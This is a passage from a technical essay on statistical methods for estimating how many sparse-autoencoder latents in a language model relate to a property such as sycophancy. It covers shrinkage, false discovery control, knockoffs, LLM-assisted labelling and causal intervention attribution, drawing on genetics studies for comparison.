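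The assumption fails when effects cluster away from zero. In Stephens's simulation of that case, the method slightly underestimated π0, so it overestimated the relevant share. He considers such distributions unlikely in most applications, but training could conceivably produce one by installing a distinct group of strong latents for one behaviour. A difference in length or style between the two sides might also shift most latents in the same direction. The software can correct for that shift by estimating where the peak lies. Correlation between cases is harder to handle, because the model treats them as independent.

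Adaptive shrinkage doesn't answer Tukey's objection to the relevant share, however, because the data can still establish only a minimum for that share. In what Stephens calls the "spiky" case, many effects are too close to zero to detect, and the method can grossly overestimate π0, the proportion of effects that are exactly zero, even though the effects have the unimodal distribution it assumes.

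Using standard errors as well as z-scores could help with latents, since some fire on hundreds of responses and others on only a few. Stephens simulated a dataset in which half the measurements had ten times the standard error of the rest. The noisy half made the older methods less confident about the precise half, but adaptive shrinkage gave the precise measurements the same results as it did without the noisy half. This works if the size of an effect is unrelated to its standard error. Latents with large activations tend to have both larger differences and larger standard errors, so it seems sensible to divide each latent's effect by its standard deviation first, as in the example above.

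Stephens also proposes replacing the local fdr with the local false sign rate, which is the probability of getting an effect's sign wrong if one had to guess it:

local false sign rate = min{P(β ≥ 0 | data), P(β ≤ 0 | data)}

Suppose an effect has a 95% probability of being negative, a 3% probability of being exactly zero (the local fdr) and a 2% probability of being positive. The best guess is "negative", which has a 5% probability of being wrong. For a latent, the sign shows whether it is more active on sycophantic responses or on the others, which anyone monitoring it would need to know.

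The sign rate depends less on π0 than the local fdr does. At a z-score of 0, the local fdr can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on π0, but the sign rate is always at least 0.5 if positive and negative effects are equally common. The sign rate still depends somewhat on whether null effects are exactly zero. In the original example, a latent with a z-score of 3 has a local fdr and a sign rate of 0.54. In the version with tiny effects, its local fdr is 0 and its sign rate is about 0.21. The sign rate is lower there because a guess about the sign of a tiny effect is right at least half the time, while any guess about the sign of an exact zero counts as wrong.

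### Counting the DNA variants that affect a trait

Geneticists have a lot of experience estimating how many small effects contribute to a trait. They study variants, which are places in the genome where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. One very large study of height identified 697 regions of the genome that passed a strict threshold, but together these explained only 16% of the variation between people. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) applied adaptive shrinkage to all the variants in that study and estimated that 62% of them were associated with a non-zero effect on height.

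Many of those variants don't affect height themselves. Variants that lie close together tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect looks associated with height if a neighbour has one. Boyle and colleagues estimated the share associated with height separately for variants with few and with many such neighbours. From the trend, they inferred that about 3.8% of variants actually affect height, compared with the 62% that look associated with it. Combining several lines of evidence, they estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect it. Counts of latents can be inflated in the same way, because a latent that usually fires alongside a flattery latent will also get a high score.

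They checked the result on a second, smaller group of people by comparing the direction of each variant's effect in that group with its direction in the large study. The directions tended to agree even for variants with p-values as large as 0.5. The median variant was associated with a difference of 0.14 mm in height, about a tenth of the typical figure for variants that passed the strict threshold. The same check would be easy with latents if a second contrast set were available. The second set would have to be written independently, because if researchers simply split the first set, any imbalance in it, such as the "keys" sentences, would appear in both halves.

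Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021), in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, studied simpler traits: the blood levels of urate, testosterone and the growth-related protein IGF-1. They simulated traits with known numbers of causal variants, ran adaptive shrinkage on the simulated data and looked for the number that best reproduced the real results. They estimated about 4,000 causal variants for testosterone, 12,000 for urate and 80,000 for height, out of 4.4 million variants. They assumed that causal effects follow a single normal distribution. A different program that allowed a mixture of two normal distributions fitted the data better and gave roughly three times as many causal variants for the molecular traits, but fewer for height.

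Boyle and colleagues propose an "omnigenic" model to explain why so many variants matter. Some "core" genes affect a trait directly, such as the genes that move urate in and out of the blood. But genes regulate each other through such dense networks that any gene active in the relevant tissue is probably only a few steps from a core gene, and so has some small effect on the trait. These peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to more than the core genes' large ones. The urate results fit this model fairly well. Eight of the ten known urate transport genes were near strong associations, and one of them accounted for 20% of the heritability (the part of the variation that comes from genetic differences). The rest of the core pathways accounted for only about 10%.

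A latent for flattery might be like a core gene, and latents for second-person pronouns or polite openings might be like peripheral ones. Boyle and colleagues accept that core and peripheral genes may differ only in degree. But even in their model not everything is relevant, because parts of the genome that were inactive in the relevant tissues contributed little or nothing to the diseases they examined.

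There is also reason to doubt that effects would be as diffuse among latents as among genes. O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* that natural selection keeps mutations with large effects rare, so common variants with small effects explain most of the variation. According to their evolutionary models, traits would be orders of magnitude less polygenic without this selection. Training has no obvious equivalent. Genetics is therefore weak evidence about how effects are distributed among latents, although it does show that one can estimate a distribution of small effects.

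### Measures that do not depend on exact zeros

One way to avoid the problem of exact zeros is to choose a size δ and estimate the share of latents whose effects are larger than that:

π(δ) = (number of latents with |effect| > δ) / m

Adaptive shrinkage estimates this share directly, as the part of the fitted distribution outside −δ to δ. In the version of the example with tiny effects, π(0.05) is about 3.5%, or 580 latents. With δ at 0.1 it is 2.3%, and at 0.2 it is 0.7%. These are the true shares, so collecting more responses improves the estimates of them but doesn't change the shares themselves. δ has no natural value, so it seems best to report the share for several values. With 450 responses on each side, the standard error is 0.067, and an estimate for a δ well below that would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

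For individual tests, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers who find effects of exactly zero implausible should test against a minimum effect, rather than turn to errors of sign as Gelman does.

O'Connor and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off. They object that an estimate of the number of non-zero effects only picks up effects above some detection threshold, which depends on the sample size and the model. In their simulations with 400 large and 9,600 small effects, the usual estimates of this number changed with the sample size. Two earlier sets of estimates for real traits had a correlation of only 0.20 (on a logarithmic scale), largely because they disagreed about intelligence and depression. O'Connor and colleagues instead calculate an effective number of variants:

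effective number = 3M / κ, where κ = E[β⁴] / (E[β²])²

Here M is the number of variants, E is the average over all of them, and κ is the kurtosis, which is large when a few effects are much bigger than the rest and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If m variants have effects drawn from the same normal distribution and the others have no effect, the effective number is m. Adding thousands of tiny effects barely changes the effective number. In one of the paper's examples, 100 variants affect a trait, but 4 of them account for a sixth of the heritability each and the other 96 share the remaining third, so the effective number is about 9.

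For real traits, the effective number was about 10 for red hair, 3,600 for height and 14,000 for schizophrenia. The other methods counted 80,000 or more variants for height. The effective number is much lower because it gives little weight to the variants with the weakest effects.

A rough version for latents can be computed from the z-scores alone. If each z-score is a true effect plus standard normal noise, the average squared effect is A = mean(z²) − 1 and the average fourth power of the effect is B = mean(z⁴) − 6·mean(z²) + 3. The effective number is then 3m·A²/B. In the example with tiny effects, it is about 900, close to the 819 latents with larger effects. The result is very sensitive to the noise variance and would be about twice as large if that variance were 1.1 instead of 1.

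A simpler measure is the smallest number of latents that account for half of the total squared effect. In the example it is about 110, or 0.7% of the dictionary. It is also less sensitive than the effective number to a single extreme latent. Suppose one latent reflects an accident of the prompts, as the "keys" latent did, and its true effect is 20 times the standard error. The effective number would fall from about 900 to about 220, because it uses fourth powers, which exaggerate large effects. The simpler measure would fall only from about 110 to 90.

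Both measures describe how concentrated the effects are, so neither would change if every latent's effect doubled, whereas π(δ) would rise. Geneticists square a variant's effect because, in standardised units, this gives the heritability it explains, but the total squared effect of a set of latents has no comparable meaning, particularly when many of them fire together.

### The two-groups reply

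Defenders of the two-groups model can reply that "null" need not mean exactly zero. Efron considered a case in which 90% of true effects came from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% from one centred on 2.5. None of the effects was exactly zero, but it was still reasonable to call the first group uninteresting. When he fitted the null distribution to the scores near zero (an empirical null), it was wider than the standard normal because it included the small effects. The resulting local fdr closely matched the true probability that a case had an effect below 1.5, while the local fdr based on the standard normal matched it poorly.

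This answers much of the objection. In the example with tiny effects, Efron's formulas with an empirical null would give a relevant share of about 1.8% with 450 responses on each side, 3.8% with 4,500, 4.5% with 45,000 and 4.6% with 450,000. The estimate levels off near 5% instead of rising towards 100% because the null distribution widens as the tiny effects become detectable.

Splitting effects into null and non-null works in the example because there is a large clump of tiny effects and a separate, much wider group. If effects ranged smoothly from tiny to large, the boundary would depend on which curve the researchers fitted to the centre. Efron accepts that the line between null and non-null can blur. When there is no large clump near zero, as may be true of his data on differences in test results within schools, he thinks it could be reasonable to estimate the effects instead of testing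 them. Nobody knows yet whether latents form such a clump, so researchers should plot the estimated distribution of effects before deciding whether to split it in two.

This reply also changes the meaning of π1, which becomes the fraction of latents whose effects stand out from the bulk rather than the fraction with any relation to the property. The data determine how large an effect must be to stand out. If the small effects in one model were twice as large as those in another, an effect of the same size could count as null in the first model and relevant in the second. Comparing the models would therefore require the same stated δ for both.

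## The view that relevant features should be named or a sample labelled

An estimate that 5% of a dictionary concerns sycophancy does not identify any of the latents involved, so other researchers cannot look them up. A fitted distribution of effects has the same drawback. Supporters of the third view prefer a list, even a short one, that others can read, test and dispute.

In the audit of GPT-2 small, for example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi had a list of latents, so they could trace the top one to the prompts about keys and repeat the analysis without those prompts. Only 5 latents then passed, instead of 146. Part of the drop came from having fewer failures to test, 19 instead of 61, which raised the required t-score from 5.3 to about 6.9. Still, many of the 146 had probably been responding to one word. An estimate of the share alone would have included those latents with no sign of a problem.

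### Limiting the mistakes on a list

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a procedure from Holm (1979), *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. It sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) explains that a latent is listed only if its own p-value and every smaller one are below their thresholds. The probability that the list contains any null latents is at most 5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted this strict guarantee because a person was going to compare every listed latent with its description.

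The drawback is that the list is short. In the invented example with 16,384 latents, Holm's procedure would identify about 30 of the 819 relevant ones. This is barely better than the Bonferroni correction, because after 30 latents have been identified, the divisor has only fallen from 16,384 to 16,354.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected fraction of mistakes instead. For a limit of 10%, the procedure is:

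1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p₁, p₂, …, pₘ.
2. Find the largest k for which pₖ ≤ 0.10·k/m.
3. Name the k latents with the smallest p-values.

If every latent were null, about m·pₖ of them would have p-values of pₖ or less. The ratio m·pₖ/k therefore estimates the fraction of the list that is null, and the procedure makes the list as long as it can while keeping this estimate at or below 10%. This estimate is the tail FDR in the two-groups model with π0 set to 1. Setting π0 too high only makes the list more cautious, so we can make a reliable list without knowing the share of latents that are relevant. This is an advantage of naming the relevant latents over estimating their share, because estimates of π0 depend heavily on assumptions.

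In the example, the cut-off falls at a z-score of about 3.4. The list has about 118 latents, of which about 107 are relevant and 11 are null.

### A list measures detectability as well as share

Those 118 latents are 0.7% of the dictionary, whereas the true share is 5%. Collecting more responses would bring the two closer, as this table shows:

| Procedure | Named with 450 responses on each side | Named with 1,800 responses on each side |
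|---|---|---|
| Holm, 5% | 30 (30 relevant) | 211 (211 relevant) |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 118 (107 relevant) | 420 (380 relevant) |

The length of the list depends on both how many relevant latents there are and how easy they are to detect. The two-groups estimate has the same problem, though less severely.

Comparing models by the lengths of their lists would therefore be a mistake. Guo and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% to latents from four models on a set of eleven tasks, such as completing a sentence about which language people speak in Turkey. This identified 287 different latents in Gemma 2 9B and only 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. But they tested 648 latents in Gemma and 396 in Llama, and the dictionaries also differed, so the counts don't show that Gemma devotes fourteen times as many latents to these tasks.

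*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) describes a method that can produce a longer list than Holm's in exchange for a weaker guarantee. It limits the probability of making k or more mistakes, where the researcher chooses k. Carlson uses SAE latents to find themes in people's writing, so the results are about the texts rather than the model, but the statistical problem is the same. In one application, 1,033 survey participants explained why another person had joined a campaign to oppose defunding the police. They had seen different versions of a tweet by that person, which varied in whether the person had read an article before deciding to join. Carlson ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B, recorded whether each of 12,005 latents fired anywhere in each answer, and compared the two groups.

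To set the threshold, Carlson multiplies each answer's contribution by a random number, adds up the results to get a chance score for each latent, and records the kth largest score. Repeating this ten thousand times shows how large the kth largest score tends to get by chance. Each answer's random number is the same for every latent, so the chance scores preserve the correlations between latents. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, by contrast, assumes that the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence.

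With k = 1, the method named two latents, both about articles. With k = 5, it named 11, including one for prestigious authors and institutions and one for words such as "might". These are useful additions, but 11 out of 12,005 is too few to give a good idea of how many themes differed.

Carlson's other application used 503 answers about the causes of inflation. The null hypothesis for each latent was that it never fires on such answers, and the method rejected this for 818 of 3,915 latents, or 21%. But Carlson had already removed the latents that did not fire on any answer, so the null hypothesis was false for all 3,915. The true share was 100%, and the 818 were the latents that fired often enough for the method to reject the null hypothesis.

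### Knockoffs and the Pythia-70M study

All these lists depend on a test that scores each latent by itself. Enkhbayar applied a different method, called model-X knockoffs, which gives each latent a fake counterpart and asks whether the real latent predicts the property better than the fake one. The model was Pythia-70M, a small open model, with an SAE of 32,768 latents at layer 3. The contrast set was 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews with positive and negative labels. The procedure had five steps:

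1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation, so that there are many more sentences than latents.
2. Generate a knockoff for each of the 512 without looking at the sentiment labels. The knockoffs should have the same correlations with each other, and with the other latents, as the originals have. Swapping a latent with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.
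3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from the 512 latents and the 512 knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. For each latent, compute W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.
5. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and name the latents with W ≥ t.

The last step works because a null latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative Ws therefore estimates how many null latents have large positive ones. With t = 0.158, the study named 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or less, since a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

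Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The list supports the first claim much better than the second. If around a tenth of the 129 latents on the list are mistakes, at least 116 or so are relevant. The other 383 latents did not pass the test, but they may still be relevant, like the 712 relevant latents that the Benjamini-Hochberg list misses in the invented example.

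The signs of the Ws give a rough check. Of the 512, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Null latents should split evenly, so about 180 of the positive ones should also be null, which leaves about 152 relevant latents, or 30%. This reasoning is close to that of the two-groups model, and like the usual estimate there, it gives a minimum, because any relevant latent that scores lower than its knockoff raises the estimated number of null ones. The standard error is nearly 4 percentage points, so 30% does not contradict 25%, but it suggests that the unselected group is not all noise. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative Ws as actively misleading. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the method assumes that half of all null latents with a non-zero W have a negative one.

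The method is less able to detect relevant latents when latents are correlated. If some latents are nearly combinations of others, the recipe has to make each knockoff similar to its original. The knockoff of a relevant latent then predicts sentiment almost as well as the latent itself, so W stays near zero.

The 25% and 30% figures apply only to the 512 most active latents, which are 1.6% of the dictionary and may well be unusual. The study gives no information about the other 32,256, most of which fire less. If none of those were relevant, the 129 relevant latents would be 0.4% of the dictionary.

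The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the latents. But latents are never negative, and many are zero most of the time. The latent with the third-largest W fired on only 5% of the sentences, while its knockoff would hardly ever be exactly zero. Swapping the two would be easy to notice, so the condition in step 2 doesn't strictly hold. This may not matter much for a classifier that depends mainly on averages and correlations, but it makes the 10% limit on mistakes approximate. It would be worth repeating the study with knockoffs that are zero as often as the latents, and with several random seeds instead of one.

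### Relevance alone and relevance given the other latents

Knockoffs also differ from z-scores in the kind of relevance they measure. A z-score measures marginal relevance, which is how strongly a latent relates to the property when considered alone. The classifier in the knockoff procedure uses all the latents at once, so the procedure measures conditional relevance, which is whether a latent adds information to the others. Enkhbayar describes null latents as those with "no true association" with the label, but the knockoff method tests whether any association remains once the other latents are known.

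Suppose a latent for flattery has a z-score of 8 for its association with sycophancy, and a latent for exclamation marks is related to sycophancy only because flattery comes with exclamation marks. If the two latents have a correlation of 0.5, the second one's z-score should be about 4. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would include it in a list of relevant latents and a two-groups analysis would count it, but it is null in the conditional sense. Correlations between neighbouring DNA variants caused the same problem in the study of height.

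Redundant latents cause more trouble. If a dictionary contained two identical flattery latents, neither would add anything to the other, so both would be conditionally null even if they were the best indicators of sycophancy in the model. Conversely, a latent that tracks response length may be equally active on both sides, yet improve the predictions by correcting for other latents that fire more in long responses. It would then be conditionally relevant but marginally null. So the latents counted in the conditional share aren't always a subset of those counted in the marginal share.

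Redundancy seems to be common. In the GPT-2 audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that each of the top ten latents had averages for failures and successes at least 2.6 standard deviations apart. A classifier that used only the top latent ranked a random failure above a random success 83.9% of the time. Using all ten gave 83.7%, so the other nine added nothing, probably because they also responded to the prompts about keys. Using the top 100 raised it to 92.7%. All ten are strongly relevant by z-score, but a conditional analysis might identify only one of them as relevant, or none.

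Guo and colleagues measured how well one can predict an activation's component along a selected latent's direction from its components in other directions. They reported the variance inflation factor, which is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the fraction of the variance that is predictable. Its typical value was between 78 and 142 in the four models, and a factor of 100 means that 99% of the variance is predictable. The latents themselves are probably less predictable than these components, because their thresholds set most of their values to zero. Even so, correlations this strong would make conditional relevance hard to establish with a few thousand prompts.

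Marginal relevance seems the better basis for a share. It doesn't depend on which other latents are in the dictionary, and one can compute it for all 16,384 latents at once. But a marginal share of 5% could mean 819 separate pieces of information or a few pieces that each show up in hundreds of latents. Anyone who reports a share should say which kind of relevance they mean.

### Labelling a random sample

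The simplest way to estimate a share needs no p-values. One draws 500 latents at random, shows people the passages on which each one fires, and asks whether it concerns sycophancy. If 25 of the 500 do, the estimate is 5%. Its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.0097

or about 1 percentage point. That is close to the 0.8 points of the two-groups estimate for the same example, but without that estimate's bias towards 2.6%. The method requires no null distribution and no assumption about how many effects are weak. Correlation between latents does no harm either, because the draw is random. It also produces 500 labelled latents that anyone can inspect and dispute, so it meets most of the objection to a bare number.

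A label records what a latent seems to be about, so labelling a sample doesn't quite estimate π1, the share of latents whose activity differs across the contrast set. A latent for second-person pronouns might well fire more on sycophantic responses, but few people would say it concerns sycophancy. The labelled share could therefore be much lower than π1 even if both are correct.

The method also works poorly when the property is very rare. If only 50 of the 16,384 latents concerned sycophancy, a sample of 500 would contain about 1.5 of them on average, and about 22% of samples would contain none.

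Language models can do the labelling much more cheaply. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages on which a latent fires, with the relevant words marked, and asked it to describe the latent. This costs about $200 per million latents, so describing all 16,384 would cost about $3. Having a model check each description by using it to predict where the latent fires would add roughly $100. Labelling every latent would eliminate sampling error, leaving the labeller's mistakes as the main concern.

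Some of those mistakes are predictable. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a latent's strongest activations are precise but miss many weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range tend to be too broad. A broad description might lead a labeller to count any latent for agreement as a sycophancy latent. The passages were only 32 tokens long, and the researchers did not expect their descriptions to capture patterns across longer texts. This is a serious limitation for sycophancy, which often depends on an opinion the user gave several paragraphs earlier.

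Rare latents are another difficulty. In one dictionary of about 131,000 latents, 15% didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so there was nothing to describe. The automatic checks are also imperfect, and the best one had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the descriptions. These problems also affect studies that pick sycophancy latents by searching model-written descriptions.

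### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

If one knows how often the labeller is wrong, one can correct the estimate. Sensitivity is the fraction of relevant latents that the labeller marks as relevant, and specificity is the fraction of irrelevant ones that it marks as irrelevant. The fraction it marks as relevant, q, should then be

q = π1·sensitivity + (1 − π1)·(1 − specificity)

Solving for π1 gives

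π̂1 = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it whenever language models grade other models' answers (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025).

No one seems to have measured these error rates for sycophancy latents, but rates from another task will do for an example. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. If a model labelled latents this well and the true share was 5%, it would mark about 714 of the 819 relevant latents, plus about 497 irrelevant ones. The uncorrected share would be 7.4%, and the formula turns this back into 5%:

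(0.074 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) ≈ 0.05

Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected share is too high whenever the true share is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). That threshold is about 20% here.

When a property is rare, small errors in the specificity greatly affect the corrected share, because most of the latents the labeller marks may be irrelevant. With 50 relevant latents, the same labeller would mark about 44 of them and about 521 irrelevant ones. A result of 91 correct judgements out of 94 is consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%. Even if the true share were 5%, the corrected share would be 7.3% at a specificity of 98.9%, and an impossible −2.1% at 91%.

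The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use makes the cause explicit:

Var(π̂1) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π1)²·spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + π1²·sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here n is the number of latents that the model labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of irrelevant and relevant latents that people have also labelled. When π1 is small, the sensitivity term is close to zero, but the specificity term keeps nearly its full weight. If the model labelled all 16,384 latents and people had checked 94 irrelevant and 70 relevant ones, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points, and the specificity term would account for 97% of the variance. That standard error is twice what 500 human labels would give without the model. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 450 human labels of irrelevant latents, nearly as much work as labelling the random sample.

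There is a better way to combine the two kinds of labels, called prediction-powered inference. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample is subtracted from the model's total. A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less reliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, even the basic version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Their formulas give these results for the example, with 500 human labels of randomly chosen latents in every row:

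| Method | Standard error for a 5% share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.0 |
| Model labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.0 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.7 |

PPI++ gives a worthwhile gain at 5%. With only 50 relevant latents, however, it would reduce the standard error by just 3%, because the model's false alarms would far outnumber its correct labels.

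These methods also need the sample labelled by people to be random. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not, and Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the checked cases differ from the rest, as long as the labeller's error rates are the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction when the error rates differ. One judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with apparent confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the correction made the results worse. Anyone comparing the shares of two models would therefore need human labels for latents from both.

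People can also use labelled samples to check a two-groups estimate. In the invented example, about 823 latents have z-scores between 2 and 3 in either direction, and the two-groups analysis implies that about 140 of them, or 17%, are relevant. The analysis doesn't identify which 140, but people could label 200 of the 823 at random and see whether about 34 are relevant. A very different number would mean that the estimate is wrong or that the labels and the z-scores measure different things.

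## The view that only features that change behaviour should count

A latent can be more active on sycophantic responses even though nothing later in the model depends on it, just as a car's speedometer tracks its speed but removing the speedometer would not slow the car down. A share based on such associations measures how much of the dictionary we could use to detect sycophancy, but supporters of the fourth view want to know how much of it produces the behaviour.

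Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a clear gap between decodability and causal effect in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as "True" or "False", and used a probe, a linear classifier that reads the truth of a statement from an activation. They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice of answer was to a small change in the latent. The top 100 on each ranking shared only 12 latents, though chance would give fewer than one.

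They then ablated some of the latents, which means removing their contribution from the activation. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%.

These results count more against probe weights than against association in general. Alignment with a probe does not measure how active a latent is. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the 16 latents they chose flipped 17.6% of answers. The gap was also smaller on statements they had not used for the rankings, at 12% for the shared latents and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

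A latent's layer may explain part of the difference. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They gave each latent an input score, for how well its direction matches the words that activate it, and an output score, for how much amplifying it promotes the words linked to its direction. Latents in the first half of the models tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few latents scored high on both. Amplifying a layer 8 latent for the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", while amplifying a layer 22 latent for hair made it write fluently about a girl with messy hair. But the output score only measures how much a latent promotes particular words, so a latent that changes behaviour through later layers could score close to zero.

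### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues give a precise definition of what an intervention does. Let H be the activations at every token after the first, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit, meaning the change that the intervention makes to H. The intervention attribution is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output would change with each number in H, so its product with the edit approximates the change in the output. For example, if ablating a latent moves the activation by −2 along its direction, and the output rises by 0.03 for each unit in that direction, the predicted change is −0.06. One backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to get gradients, is enough for every latent in the dictionary.

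Association scores do not in general determine α, even its sign. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which their activations differ, and an edit may move the activation in some other direction. To see this, take two prompts with activations x₁ and x₂, choose a direction v perpendicular to x₁ − x₂, and define

F_t(x) = F(x) + t·v·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero at both x₁ and x₂, so F_t gives the same outputs as F on both prompts, and every association score stays the same. But moving the activation by ε along v changes F_t by εt more than it changes F, and t can be any number.

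This proves that observations alone are not enough, but not that they usually mislead. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so over 99.9% of a typical edit lay outside the directions they had observed. A larger contrast set would leave fewer directions unobserved. Researchers who have the model's weights can also compute the gradient.

Guo and colleagues next worked out why a probe's predictions go wrong. Their probe is a regression of the output on the latent's direction, and its slope implies a change ρ(Δ) for any edit. The gap has exactly three parts:

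ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Their toy examples isolate one part each. The two activations in the first and third rows are equally likely.

| Part | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual: the slope across prompts differs from the local slope | x is −1 or 1, the output is x³, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term: the edit leaves out something that normally varies with the latent | Two numbers are always equal, the output is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
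| Edit-gradient covariance: the edit is larger where the model is more sensitive | x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The second row is the same case as the speedometer. The third row also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 or −1, which averages −0.5, so the probe gives the right result for the full ablation and attribution gives the wrong one. Attribution is reliable only for edits small enough that the gradient hardly changes along the way, and researchers have to check this in real models.

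Guo and colleagues did so on their eleven tasks, which also include naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. The attribution was typically 3% to 5% as large as the probe's slope. They also tested how well it predicted the effect of steering edits, which add a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation. Its predictions were almost perfect for small edits, but for edits five times as large as the latent's highest activation, the error was usually more than half the size of the predicted effect.

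When they ablated single latents, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, against 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance mainly because of how they scored it. It read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and they counted each of these predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt seldom had this problem, but their predictions still differed in sign from the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

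A comparison of ways to choose latents is more relevant to z-scores. Guo and colleagues used several rules to pick up to ten latents per task and ablated each set on new prompts. Their results imply these average changes in the log-probability of the answer, in standard deviations:

| Rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
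| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Difference in averages | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

The rank test and the difference in averages both compare prompts where the answer is likely with prompts where it is unlikely, much as a z-score would. FDFI is a more complex association method that accounts for correlations between latents. Attribution did much better than these methods in three of the models, but in Gemma-2-2B the difference in averages matched it and FDFI beat it. Association is therefore a poor guide to the strongest effects in most of these models, but it still has some use.

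One prompt shows how the rankings can differ. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first of 39 raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes well. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better on the task, so it is only an illustration.

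### Language units in ten models

Selecting by association can also find units with very large effects. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve items long, and computed Welch's t for every unit. A unit here is one number in a layer's activation, not a latent, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 such units. They then set the 1% of units with the highest t values to zero.

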